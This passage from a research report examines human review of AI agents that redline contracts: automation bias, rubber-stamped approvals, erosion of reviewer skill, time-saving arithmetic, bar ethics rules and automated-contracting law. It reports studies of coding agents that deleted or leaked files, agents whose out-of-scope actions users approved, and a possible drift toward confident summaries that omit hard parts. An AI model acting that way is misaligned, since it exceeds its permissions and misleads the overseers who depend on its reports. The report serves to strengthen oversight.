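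The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, cites this experiment as an example of automation bias. A contract tool could have the same effect if a lawyer can accept an edit with one click but has to write a new clause to reject it. Showing fallback wording alongside the preferred term, as Harvey's software does, should make it easier to disagree, but only when one of the prepared alternatives is right.

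These results may exaggerate the problem because the participants had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) noted that several experiments that found automation bias used online workers on tasks unrelated to their jobs. Three studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public.

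Wrong advice from an AI can mislead even experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one. The AI's advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements, so on this measure it did slightly more harm than good. The experts must have accepted more than 7% of the AI's wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right.

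The cadets and the medical experts had also formed their own view before they saw the AI's. A lawyer who opens finished redlines may have no view of the clause yet, and so less reason to resist a wrong suggestion.

#### Approving actions without checking them

In software, where people supervise agents every day, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let this happen, in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do. Some reports involved both problems.

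For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves any code hidden in the script. Similarly, a contract approver who accepts a redline to the definition of "fees" may not realize that it also lowers the liability limit if the screen doesn't show this.

The reports cannot show how often users stopped a harmful action, because people rarely report a problem that they prevented. Weak review was the least common of the three kinds of cause, after failures in the software that runs the agents, which contributed to 218 reports, and mistakes by the AI model, which contributed to 168. According to the study, people give up on reviewing because some sessions produce hundreds of requests, and many requests are too obscure for a user to make an informed decision.

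In 83% of the reports that gave this information, the user noticed the harm immediately. Contract reviewers rarely get such quick feedback, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle agents' requests for permission. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true figure may be higher, since people seldom like to admit carelessness.

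Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than individual approval did. Companies that replace individual approvals with standing permissions may therefore block fewer of them too.

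### Whether supervision wears away the skills it needs

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people become worse at supervising AI the longer they do it. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, "Ironies of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what the machine is doing, and so is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

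Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. An agent produces plans, actions and text faster than anyone can review them properly. Most of its requests are routine, so the supervisor gets used to deciding quickly. The agent also does the work that would have kept the supervisor's skills sharp. When a rare and serious error appears, the supervisor is out of practice and doesn't know how the agent arrived at it.

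They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their models. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that leave out the difficult parts, which would make errors even harder to catch.

The argument is especially worrying for contracts because junior lawyers learn by comparing drafts with the playbook, and agents take over that work. Senior lawyers who review redlines today spent years doing it. If juniors stop, the company may have fewer people in ten years who can tell when an agent's edit is wrong.

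*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. It draws on research into automation in several fields, developers' accounts of losing concentration, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. This evidence makes the argument plausible but does not show whether lawyers would come to catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, or how quickly.

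People might also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. They also argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. This second argument seems weaker for contracts than for software, because agents that draft contracts do produce a document for a lawyer to judge.

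#### A trial that found the opposite

Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, tested whether using AI early in a legal assignment leaves people less able to reason about it later. They expected that it would. About 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota Law School completed four tasks on one unfamiliar area of law:

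1. They wrote a memo that combined five legal sources into a single account of the rule. Half of them used the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. They wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation, again without AI.
4. Everyone used AI to revise the second memo.

The students who used AI for the first memo finished it faster, and Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that their work improved by 50% to 70%. They did no worse than the other group on the multiple-choice questions and wrote better second memos, although neither group had AI for the second memo.

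Schwarcz, one of the four researchers, explains the result in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. AI helped the students write a better account of the law, which helped them later. Once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo, early AI use made no further difference.

However, Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, says that students could consult their first memo while writing the second. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from better notes, not better understanding. The multiple-choice test is clearer evidence of understanding, and it supports the more modest conclusion that early AI use did no harm.

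The trial is good evidence against the claim that people who use AI stop thinking about the material. But it lasted about three hours, and Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with long-term use. Schwarcz says there is still no data on how AI affects lawyers' skills in the long run, and regards this as the biggest risk. The students were also told to read the sources, check the AI's answer and ask follow-up questions, which gave them much more practice at legal reasoning than an approver gets from clicking through 40 redlines.

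In the last task, students with weak memos improved them with AI, but those with strong memos tended to make them worse. Some of this could be chance, since students who score unusually well once usually score closer to average the next time. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with only 20 minutes left let the AI change careful wording without noticing the loss of precision. A lawyer who asks an agent to polish a finished clause at the end of the day could make the same mistake, and a small change of wording in a contract can alter what the parties owe.

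### What might help

Mitchell and colleagues list many possible remedies, and base most of them on research in other settings. The evidence for these remedies is uneven.

#### Citations to the source text

Worledge and colleagues gave their assistant citations because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice, whereas checkable evidence makes them rely on it less. In the trial, accuracy improved most clearly on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact, where checking a quote is much quicker than finding it. But no group saw the recommendations without citations, so the trial cannot show how much the citations helped.

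Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions in medicine, describes an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem either.

In contract review, each agent's memo should quote the text it relies on, and software should confirm that the quote is genuine. The lawyer still has to judge whether the quote supports the edit. If a clause is missing, there is nothing to quote, so the memo could instead list the sections and definitions the agent searched. This would at least show the lawyer where the agent had not looked.

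#### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. This also leaves a record of how often reviewers changed their decisions after seeing the AI's, and whether those changes were correct.

The evidence is mixed on whether it matters if people decide before or after seeing the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed patients better than doctors using conventional resources, so AI can help even when doctors see its opinion first. The cadets and medical experts described above decided before seeing the AI's answer, and some still gave up correct answers.

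Alternatively, the AI can give no answer when it is unsure, leaving the person to work it out. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), which surveyed medical staff, found that withholding uncertain answers reduced the harm from automation bias but led to more missed cases. A lawyer might similarly assume that a clause is fine because the agent did not comment on it. The tool should therefore show clearly that the agent has not reached a conclusion about the clause.

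A lawyer who first reviewed the whole contract alone would save no time. A quicker approach is to skim the counterparty's draft and write down the few issues that matter most to the deal before opening the redlines. This targets the decision that the models in RedlineBench handled worst. It would also help the lawyer notice when the agents had left an important issue alone.

#### Showing only meaningful changes

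Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the agent changed, instead of having to approve each technical command. The agent can also see the effects of its own commands and undo them.

Agents noticed and reversed the harm in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. The system held the changes from the other three for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, it interrupted users less often without reducing the success rate. These results support using the design to reduce interruptions and make mistakes reversible, but they don't show how often a person would spot the three harmful changes left for review.

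For the software contract, a similar display might show how the edits change the most the supplier would owe after a data breach, such as "from $50,000 to no limit." That is more informative to a lawyer than a few inserted words. The display could also group punctuation changes and renumbered clauses at the end.

The software may misjudge which edits are meaningful, since a change to a definition can look trivial. The lawyer should be able to open the full list of changes, and the software should never hide edits to definitions, amounts or dates.

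#### Planted errors

Planted errors, which Reid and colleagues also propose, measure the catch rate directly. Real errors may be too rare for this. If the agents get 2% of their edits wrong, a lawyer who reviews 40 edits will see less than one wrong edit on average. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error should take a break, change tasks or get more training.

A useful estimate of a lawyer's catch rate requires a fair number of planted errors. If a lawyer finds 16 out of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If the lawyer finds 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. To plant enough errors, a legal department may have to combine several lawyers' results over months, and the combined rate describes the review process better than it describes any one lawyer.

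The errors should also resemble the agents' real ones, and the company should count visible errors separately from omissions. Students in the Los Angeles trial spoiled some correct edits, so the company should record how often lawyers do the same.

Reviewers who know they are being tested with planted errors may look harder for a while, which is useful in itself but makes the measured catch rate too high. There is little direct evidence on whether planted errors keep people alert over the long term, but they are useful for measuring the catch rate even if they don't.

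#### Rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotating people between tasks, including between doing the same work with and without AI. Rotation could reduce fatigue, and regular work without AI could preserve skill. The support for this is mostly indirect. Turan's simulation assumed that reviewers tire, so it cannot show that rotation works. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made experts' errors larger but did not make them follow wrong advice more often. Bednar and colleagues advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or short of time.

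Rotation also causes a problem in contract work, because a new lawyer who takes over halfway through a negotiation does not know what each side has already conceded, which is the knowledge that agents most often lack. It makes more sense to keep one lawyer on each deal and limit how many reviews that lawyer does in a row. The company could also ask each lawyer to review an occasional contract without AI, then compare the result with the agents' redlines to see what the lawyer and the agents had each missed.

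#### Tracking review time and approval rates

If lawyers approve the same share of edits in less and less time, they may have stopped reading carefully. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern, and for reviews that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. The data are easy to collect because the software already records when a lawyer opens and approves a draft.

Review times and approval rates are also easy to misread. In the Los Angeles trial, review time fell by a quarter while accuracy rose, so faster reviews can also be more accurate. Williams notes that a high approval rate may mean either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient.

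Very short review times are easier to interpret. A 40-page contract may contain 16,000 words, which take about an hour to read at 250 words a minute. A lawyer who approves it after six minutes has not read it in full, even if the log records a review. In less extreme cases, the company also needs to know what share of planted errors the lawyers catch. If review times fall but the catch rate holds steady, the lawyers have probably become more efficient. If both fall, they are probably reading less carefully.

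Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees. It may also stop working once people know about it, since a lawyer who has to meet a minimum review time can leave the document open and do something else. They suggest removing targets that reward volume and barring anyone who benefits when the agents' work is approved from approving it. For a sales contract, that would rule out a manager whose bonus depends on signing the deal.

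## When drafting by AI and checking by people saves time

Suppose a lawyer working alone needs h minutes to review and redline a contract. With agents, the lawyer instead spends r minutes checking their draft. A share q of the drafts is usable after the check, and the lawyer redoes the rest from scratch. The average time per contract is then:

r + (1 − q) × h

The agents save time when this is less than h, which simplifies to:

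r < q × h

If the lawyer needs 180 minutes alone and half the drafts are usable, the check must take less than 90 minutes to save time. With a 60-minute check, the total is 60 + 90 = 150 minutes on average, half an hour less than working alone. With a 100-minute check, it is 190 minutes, which is longer than working without AI. The agents' running time hardly matters, since Harvey's team of agents takes less than four minutes.

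On short tasks, AI drafting saves time only if the check is quick. In the LegalBenchmarks.ai drafting study, lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task and the AI tools took seconds, according to LawNext. The best tool's drafts were reliable 73% of the time. A lawyer who redrafted the rest from scratch would save time on average only if each check took less than about nine and a half minutes.

In some respects, the formula underestimates the time AI saves. A lawyer seldom has to discard a whole set of redlines because three of them are wrong. If repairing a faulty draft takes 60 minutes instead of 180, the total with a 100-minute check falls to 130 minutes, which saves time. The leading model in Vals AI's test failed most tasks but met 96% of the criteria, so many of its failures might need only a repair.

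People's drafts need checking too. If a senior lawyer would have spent 40 minutes checking a junior's redlines, the human process takes 220 minutes, and using the agents saves time only if checking their draft takes less than 110 minutes. But most of the time saved would be the junior's, and the senior lawyer, whose time is more expensive, would do the extra checking.

### OpenAI's estimate for professional work

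*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes the same calculation for a test that OpenAI built from real professional work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied the tasks and their own finished work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared that work with a model's attempt, with neither labelled.

Across 220 tasks, the professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The researchers set q to the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the model's work. The table gives speeds relative to a professional working alone.

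| Model | Share preferred to the professional's work | Speed without any review | Speed with review and failures redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

A model had to win about 27% of comparisons (109 divided by 404) to save any time. GPT-4o fell short, so using it would have slowed the professionals down. GPT-5 made the work 12% faster and reduced its cost by a factor of 1.18. If the professional kept asking for new attempts until one was good enough, work with GPT-5 rose to 1.39 times the unaided speed, but work with GPT-4o fell to 0.46 times because every failed attempt required another review.

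These results depend heavily on what counts as usable. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a draft as a failure unless it beat the professional's work, so even after a tie the professional redid the task. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losses, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic. If professionals redid only drafts that poor, they would redo at most about 18% of tasks, and the average time would fall from 404 minutes to about 185. A lawyer who rewrites every clause not in their own style could therefore lose most of the time saved.

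Newer models should produce more usable drafts. But even if every draft were usable, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each one and could work at most 3.7 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from faster reviews.

The estimate also relies on weak data. The professionals reported their own working times, although other experts checked them. The review times come from graders comparing pieces of work, and a lawyer who has to answer for a contract might read more slowly. The calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's losses. That is especially serious for contracts, where one bad clause can cost far more than the lawyer's time.

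### Trials with law students

Randomised trials measure how long the whole job takes, so they don't need an estimate of q. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such trial on legal analysis, run in the summer of 2023. Fifty-nine law students each completed four tasks, two with GPT-4 and two without.

| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved | Change in grade (4-point scale) |
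|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint for a lawsuit | 161 | 122 | 24% | +0.17 |
| Contract | 70 | 48 | 32% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | 37 | 29 | 21% | +0.07 |
| Memo to a client | 244 | 216 | 12% | −0.07 |

Students saved the most time on the contract, which was also the only task where quality improved by a statistically significant amount. The contract was easy to draft. It was a plain-English agreement of up to two pages between a homeowner and a house painter, and the students received the main terms in advance. They saved the least time on the client memo, which required them to read four court cases and give advice. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old.

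In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer tools in autumn 2024: o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal tool built on GPT-4o. Each of the 127 students did six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

Those percentages are much larger than the time savings because they also count improvements in quality. The trial's registration, Barry and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, defines productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes taken. A student whose work is 10% better and takes 30% less time therefore counts as 57% more productive. LawNext, reporting on an earlier version of the paper, gives time savings of 14–37% for Vincent AI and 12–28% for o1-preview in five of the six tasks. These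 smaller figures are more useful to a legal department deciding how many lawyers it needs.

On the trial's one contract task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement, neither tool improved quality, although both did on four of the other five tasks, which were mostly about litigation. Needham (2025) also reports this result for the contract in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*. The two trials give good evidence that AI speeds up legal drafting but mixed evidence that it makes contracts better.

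In both trials the students timed themselves and included any checking they chose to do. Choi and colleagues told students to stop once they felt comfortable giving the work to a supervising attorney, so the measured time excluded the supervisor's review. GPT-4 saved students about 22 minutes on the contract, but there would be no overall saving if the supervisor needed 22 more minutes to check a draft written with AI than one written without it.

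Evidence from 2026 shows similar savings. Students in the Los Angeles trial spent about a quarter less time on each requirement. Thomson Reuters' product page *CoCounsel Legal* cites a 33% average reduction in time spent on document review, research and drafting. That figure comes from customers' actual work, but it is weak evidence because Thomson Reuters sells the product and commissioned the study from the research firm Forrester.

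Models have become much stronger since the student trials and may save more time. But AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter that expects AI to spread slowly, argues in a report on law that better models have not yet made legal products more reliable. It attributes this to the time firms need to adapt their work and train people to use the tools.

### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that checking may use up most of what lawyers gain from AI. AI models have no direct connection to reality, and users cannot see how the models reach their answers. Lawyers also have strict duties to be honest and not to mislead a court. Any gain in efficiency therefore "will be met by a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output, so the net value of AI to lawyers will often be negligible.

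According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj also argues that more important outputs need more checking, and that automatic checks don't solve the problem because they may have the same flaws. This fits the earlier finding that a second agent is a weak check on the first.

The verification-value paradox is an argument about what lawyers ought to do, not a measurement of how long they take. Yuvaraj calls it a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critical article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that the paradox rests on no new empirical evidence. It adds that lawyers use AI for parts of a case, so a tool that is poor at legal research can still be useful for other work.

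The time formula makes the claim easier to test. Let s be the share of the original work that the lawyer has to repeat in order to check a draft, so that r = s × h. The condition for saving time becomes:

s < q

If a check repeats a tenth of the work, AI saves time even when only a fifth of its drafts are usable. If the checker has to redo the whole analysis, AI cannot save time even if every draft is usable. The paradox therefore holds only for some tasks.

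In the student trials, students saved time even after checking the work to their own satisfaction, which contradicts the general claim that checking takes up the time saved by AI drafting. The claim could still be true for a lawyer who has to verify everything before signing.

How the AI presents its work also changes s. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave law students either AI summaries of legal complaints or the complaints themselves with AI highlighting. Highlighting cut task time by 30%, but summaries alone saved no time, as Worledge and colleagues note in their review of earlier research. This is probably because readers can go straight to a highlighted passage, while checking a summary carefully means comparing it with the whole document.

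AI drafting can save a lot of time even when checking takes up nearly all of the time that remains. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of software developers, one participant described drafting a 90-page document in 20 minutes and finishing it, including review, in two days instead of two weeks. This is one person's recollection, but it shows why the time spent checking matters only relative to the time the original job took.

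The paradox looks stronger when a person has to check many small answers. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports how long people took to review AI answers to questions about contracts, some as simple as the contract's name and date. Two reviewers each needed about eight hours for 99 answers, or roughly five minutes per answer. At that rate, checking the results for 40 playbook rules would take more than three hours, longer than the lawyer in the first example needs to do the whole job alone. However, the reviewers were assessing the quality of the answers, which may take longer than approving an edit.

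*LeMAJ* estimates that reviewers could save about 30% of their time by checking only the answers that an automatic judge flags. They would then miss any errors in the other answers.

### Which contract tasks are quick to check

A check is quick when the lawyer can compare the result with something already written down, and slow when the lawyer has to search the whole contract or think through the deal again. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) suggests that verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work, but the stakes are not a reliable guide to how long a check takes. The liability limit is one of the most important terms in the software contract, yet a lawyer can confirm in seconds that the redline asks for 24 months' fees, as the playbook requires. Confirming that no definition elsewhere weakens the limit takes much longer.

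The table sorts common tasks this way. Its last column is a judgement based on the formula and the errors described earlier, not a measurement.

| Task for the agents | What the lawyer does to check it | Likely time saving |
|---|---|---|
| Find the renewal date or notice period | Reads the highlighted passage | Large |
| Insert the playbook's wording in a clause | Compares the edit with the playbook | Large |
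| Draft a routine contract from agreed terms | Reads it once against the list of terms | Moderate |
| Explain how an unusual clause would work | Reads the clause and everything it refers to | Small |
| Confirm that the contract contains no other dangerous terms | Reads the whole contract | Little or none |
| Choose what to demand and what to concede | Works through the deal again | Little or none |

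The agents' work on the last two tasks may still reveal a problem the lawyer would have missed. That would improve the contract, but it wouldn't save time.

Some parts of a contract review are quick to check and others are slow, which limits the saving on the whole job. Suppose the lawyer spends 60 of the 180 minutes reading the contract, 80 comparing it with the playbook and writing redlines, and 40 deciding what to ask for. If the agents do the comparison and the redlines, and the lawyer checks them in 25 minutes, the total falls to 125 minutes, a saving of 31%. Even if the redlines needed no checking, 100 minutes of work would remain. To save much more, the lawyer would have to skip reading the contract, and would then probably miss terms that no playbook rule covers.

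### What happened to review when output doubled

Even if AI saves time on each piece of work, reviewers can become overloaded when people produce more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them.

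By April 2026, the average developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. He and his colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, and cannot tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

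The company kept up mainly by moving review to software. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developer.

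The share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

Open-source AI projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by about eight percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused it.

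A legal department would probably not see the same surge in volume, because the number of contracts depends on how many deals the company makes, while developers can always propose more changes. A software company can also reverse a bad change the next morning, whereas a buyer who has signed a bad liability clause needs the supplier's consent to change it. The software company's stable reversal rate therefore gives a legal department little reason to review less.

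Contract reviewers could still face the same pressure. A lawyer with 40 hours a week can handle about 13 contracts at 180 minutes each, or 16 at 150 minutes. If 20 arrive, some have to wait unless the company adds lawyers or shortens the checks. Cutting each check from 60 minutes to 30 would let the lawyer finish all 20, as long as the lawyer still redid half the drafts.

A shorter check always looks better under the time formula, because the formula leaves out the errors that the check misses. At the earlier rate of $50 for ten minutes, cutting 30 minutes from a check saves $150. But if the shorter check raises the chance of missing a $100,000 mistake by more than 0.15 percentage points, the company loses money on average.

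## Who is responsible for an approved contract

A lawyer who cuts a review short to clear a backlog is still professionally responsible for the contract that goes out. Approval matters less in contract law, because terms can bind a company even if nobody there has read them. Regulators have required human oversight of AI in some legal settings, but few of those rules apply to commercial contracts.

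### How much checking professional rules require

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with their own changes. Three of them bear directly on supervised agents:

- Rule 1.1 requires competence, including the thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs.
- Rule 5.1 requires managers and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers under them follow the rules.
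- Rule 5.3 imposes a similar duty for help from people who are not lawyers. In 2012 the ABA changed the word "Assistants" in its title to "Assistance", and the comments on the rule cover technology, as Meyers and Adler (2026), in *Who supervises the system?*, point out.

These rules also apply to a company's in-house lawyers but not to its purchasing managers, so a company that lets managers approve redlines without involving a lawyer loses this protection.

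In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA's ethics committee applied the rules to generative AI and concluded that how much a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all. The lawyer can first check the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts, and rely on the tool for the rest if those summaries are accurate. But lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that needs a lawyer's personal judgement.

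Under this approach, a lawyer could let well-tested agents find the assignment clauses in 500 old contracts and check only some of their results, but would have to decide personally whether to offer the 12-month liability fallback in return for the data breach exemption. The committee did not say how large the test of the agents should be. Finding no errors in 30 contracts is still consistent with an error rate of almost 10%, as calculated earlier, so a trial that small is a weak reason to skip checking the rest.

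#### Newer guidance on agents

The committee wrote Opinion 512 before agents were common in legal work, and Meyers and Adler think the Model Rules still don't directly address agents' autonomy. State bars have started to do so. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells lawyers to increase their oversight as a system becomes more autonomous. It says lawyers must not let agents make substantive legal decisions or act for a client without meaningful supervision and review. They also must not let agents send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review, which in effect means a person must approve a redline before it goes to the counterparty.

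California is also stricter than the ABA on routine work, because it holds lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs". A proposed comment on its competence rule would require lawyers to verify any AI output they use in representing a client. Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, objects that lawyers who check only the final document may miss errors in the agent's earlier steps, while those who check every step redo the work and lose the benefit of the agent. This is a real dilemma, although Stephens works for a company that sells services to lawyers.

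This objection is weaker for a redline than for some other legal work. If an agent misreads the liability clause and proposes a bad edit, the lawyer can see the error by comparing the edit with the contract and the playbook, without retracing the agent's steps. The objection is stronger for clauses the agent missed, because there is no redline to check.

Florida may set a firmer limit. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed advisory opinion under which agents should never negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. An ethics committee was due to vote on it in December 2026, with a final vote likely in the spring. "Claims" normally means disputes, but work that calls for a lawyer's own judgement could also include deciding which contract terms to concede.

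Other states have mostly applied existing duties. Alabama's 2026 opinion covers agents but creates no new obligations, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved in October, include a separate guideline on agents and other "systems authorized to act".

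Sources still disagree about whether an agent counts as an assistant under Rule 5.3. Thomson Reuters' *Ethical requirements* treats it as one and concludes that lawyers must supervise it as they would a person. Oregon's bar applies the rule to the company that provides the agent, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). On that view, supervision would include choosing a suitable vendor and agreeing on how it handles client data. California avoids the question by treating the supervision of agents as part of a lawyer's own competence. On any of these views, the lawyer must check the draft, because approving it makes it the lawyer's work.

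In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) takes a similar position. Its warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), states that AI has no legal personality and that solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. The SRA asks for a "proportionate, risk-based approach", so the amount of checking can vary with the task. The regulator of barristers is more wary. According to Legal Cheek, it rates both drafting with AI and using agents as high risk, and advises "absolute caution" with agents.

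Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require reasonable efforts, so not every missed error is a breach of professional rules. Even a careful lawyer can overlook a definition on page 40. The client may have a negligence claim if the lawyer's check fell below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer. Approving a 40-page contract in six minutes probably would fall below that standard.

### When software accepts terms that nobody read

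In the United States, a company usually cannot avoid a contract merely because no person approved it. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 act that nearly every state has adopted, provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is any program that acts without a person's review, so the definition includes much simpler software than today's AI agents. Whether the parties reached an agreement, and what it means, still depends on ordinary contract law.

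UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* extends the same idea to international trade. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, adopted the text in July 2024, according to the UN Information Service (2024). A model law is a template with no force in a country until that country enacts it.

Under UNCITRAL's Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it is when an automated system does something, that procedure takes priority. Otherwise, the action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result is surprising. Article 8 gives the user limited protection. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if the other side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

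Suppose that the buyer's agents can send and accept terms without approval, and they mistakenly propose a liability limit of $20,000 instead of $200,000 after the supplier has offered $50,000. The supplier should realise that a customer would not ask for less protection than it had already been offered, so the buyer would have a good argument under Article 8. Now suppose that the agents accept a limit of $100,000 when the buyer needed $200,000. The supplier would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the buyer would probably be bound by that limit. Plausible mistakes are therefore the ones that an approver is most likely to miss and that the law is least likely to undo.

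#### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known court case on contracts between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set its own prices. In 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut off market data its exchange needed. B2C2's programmer had included fallback prices for when there was too little data, set at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system then automatically traded customers' holdings to B2C2 at those prices.

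Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had traded by mistake and B2C2 had known it. No one at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades. They found that he had not set the prices to exploit someone else's mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for cancelling them.

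The court relied on these programs being deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input. AI agents are less predictable, and the person who wrote their instructions may have no view about a particular clause. It is therefore uncertain how courts would apply the programmer test to AI agents. In a negotiated contract, however, a lawyer on the other side often reads the redline, and a court could ask directly what that lawyer knew.

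#### How a company can make approval count

A company has more control over this before the contract than after it, because it can agree with the supplier at the start that no term binds either side until a named officer signs the final document. Article 7 gives such an agreed procedure priority. The buyer's agents could then exchange drafts without committing the buyer to anything. Limits set in the buyer's own software on the agents' authority do not have the same effect, because the supplier may not know about them.

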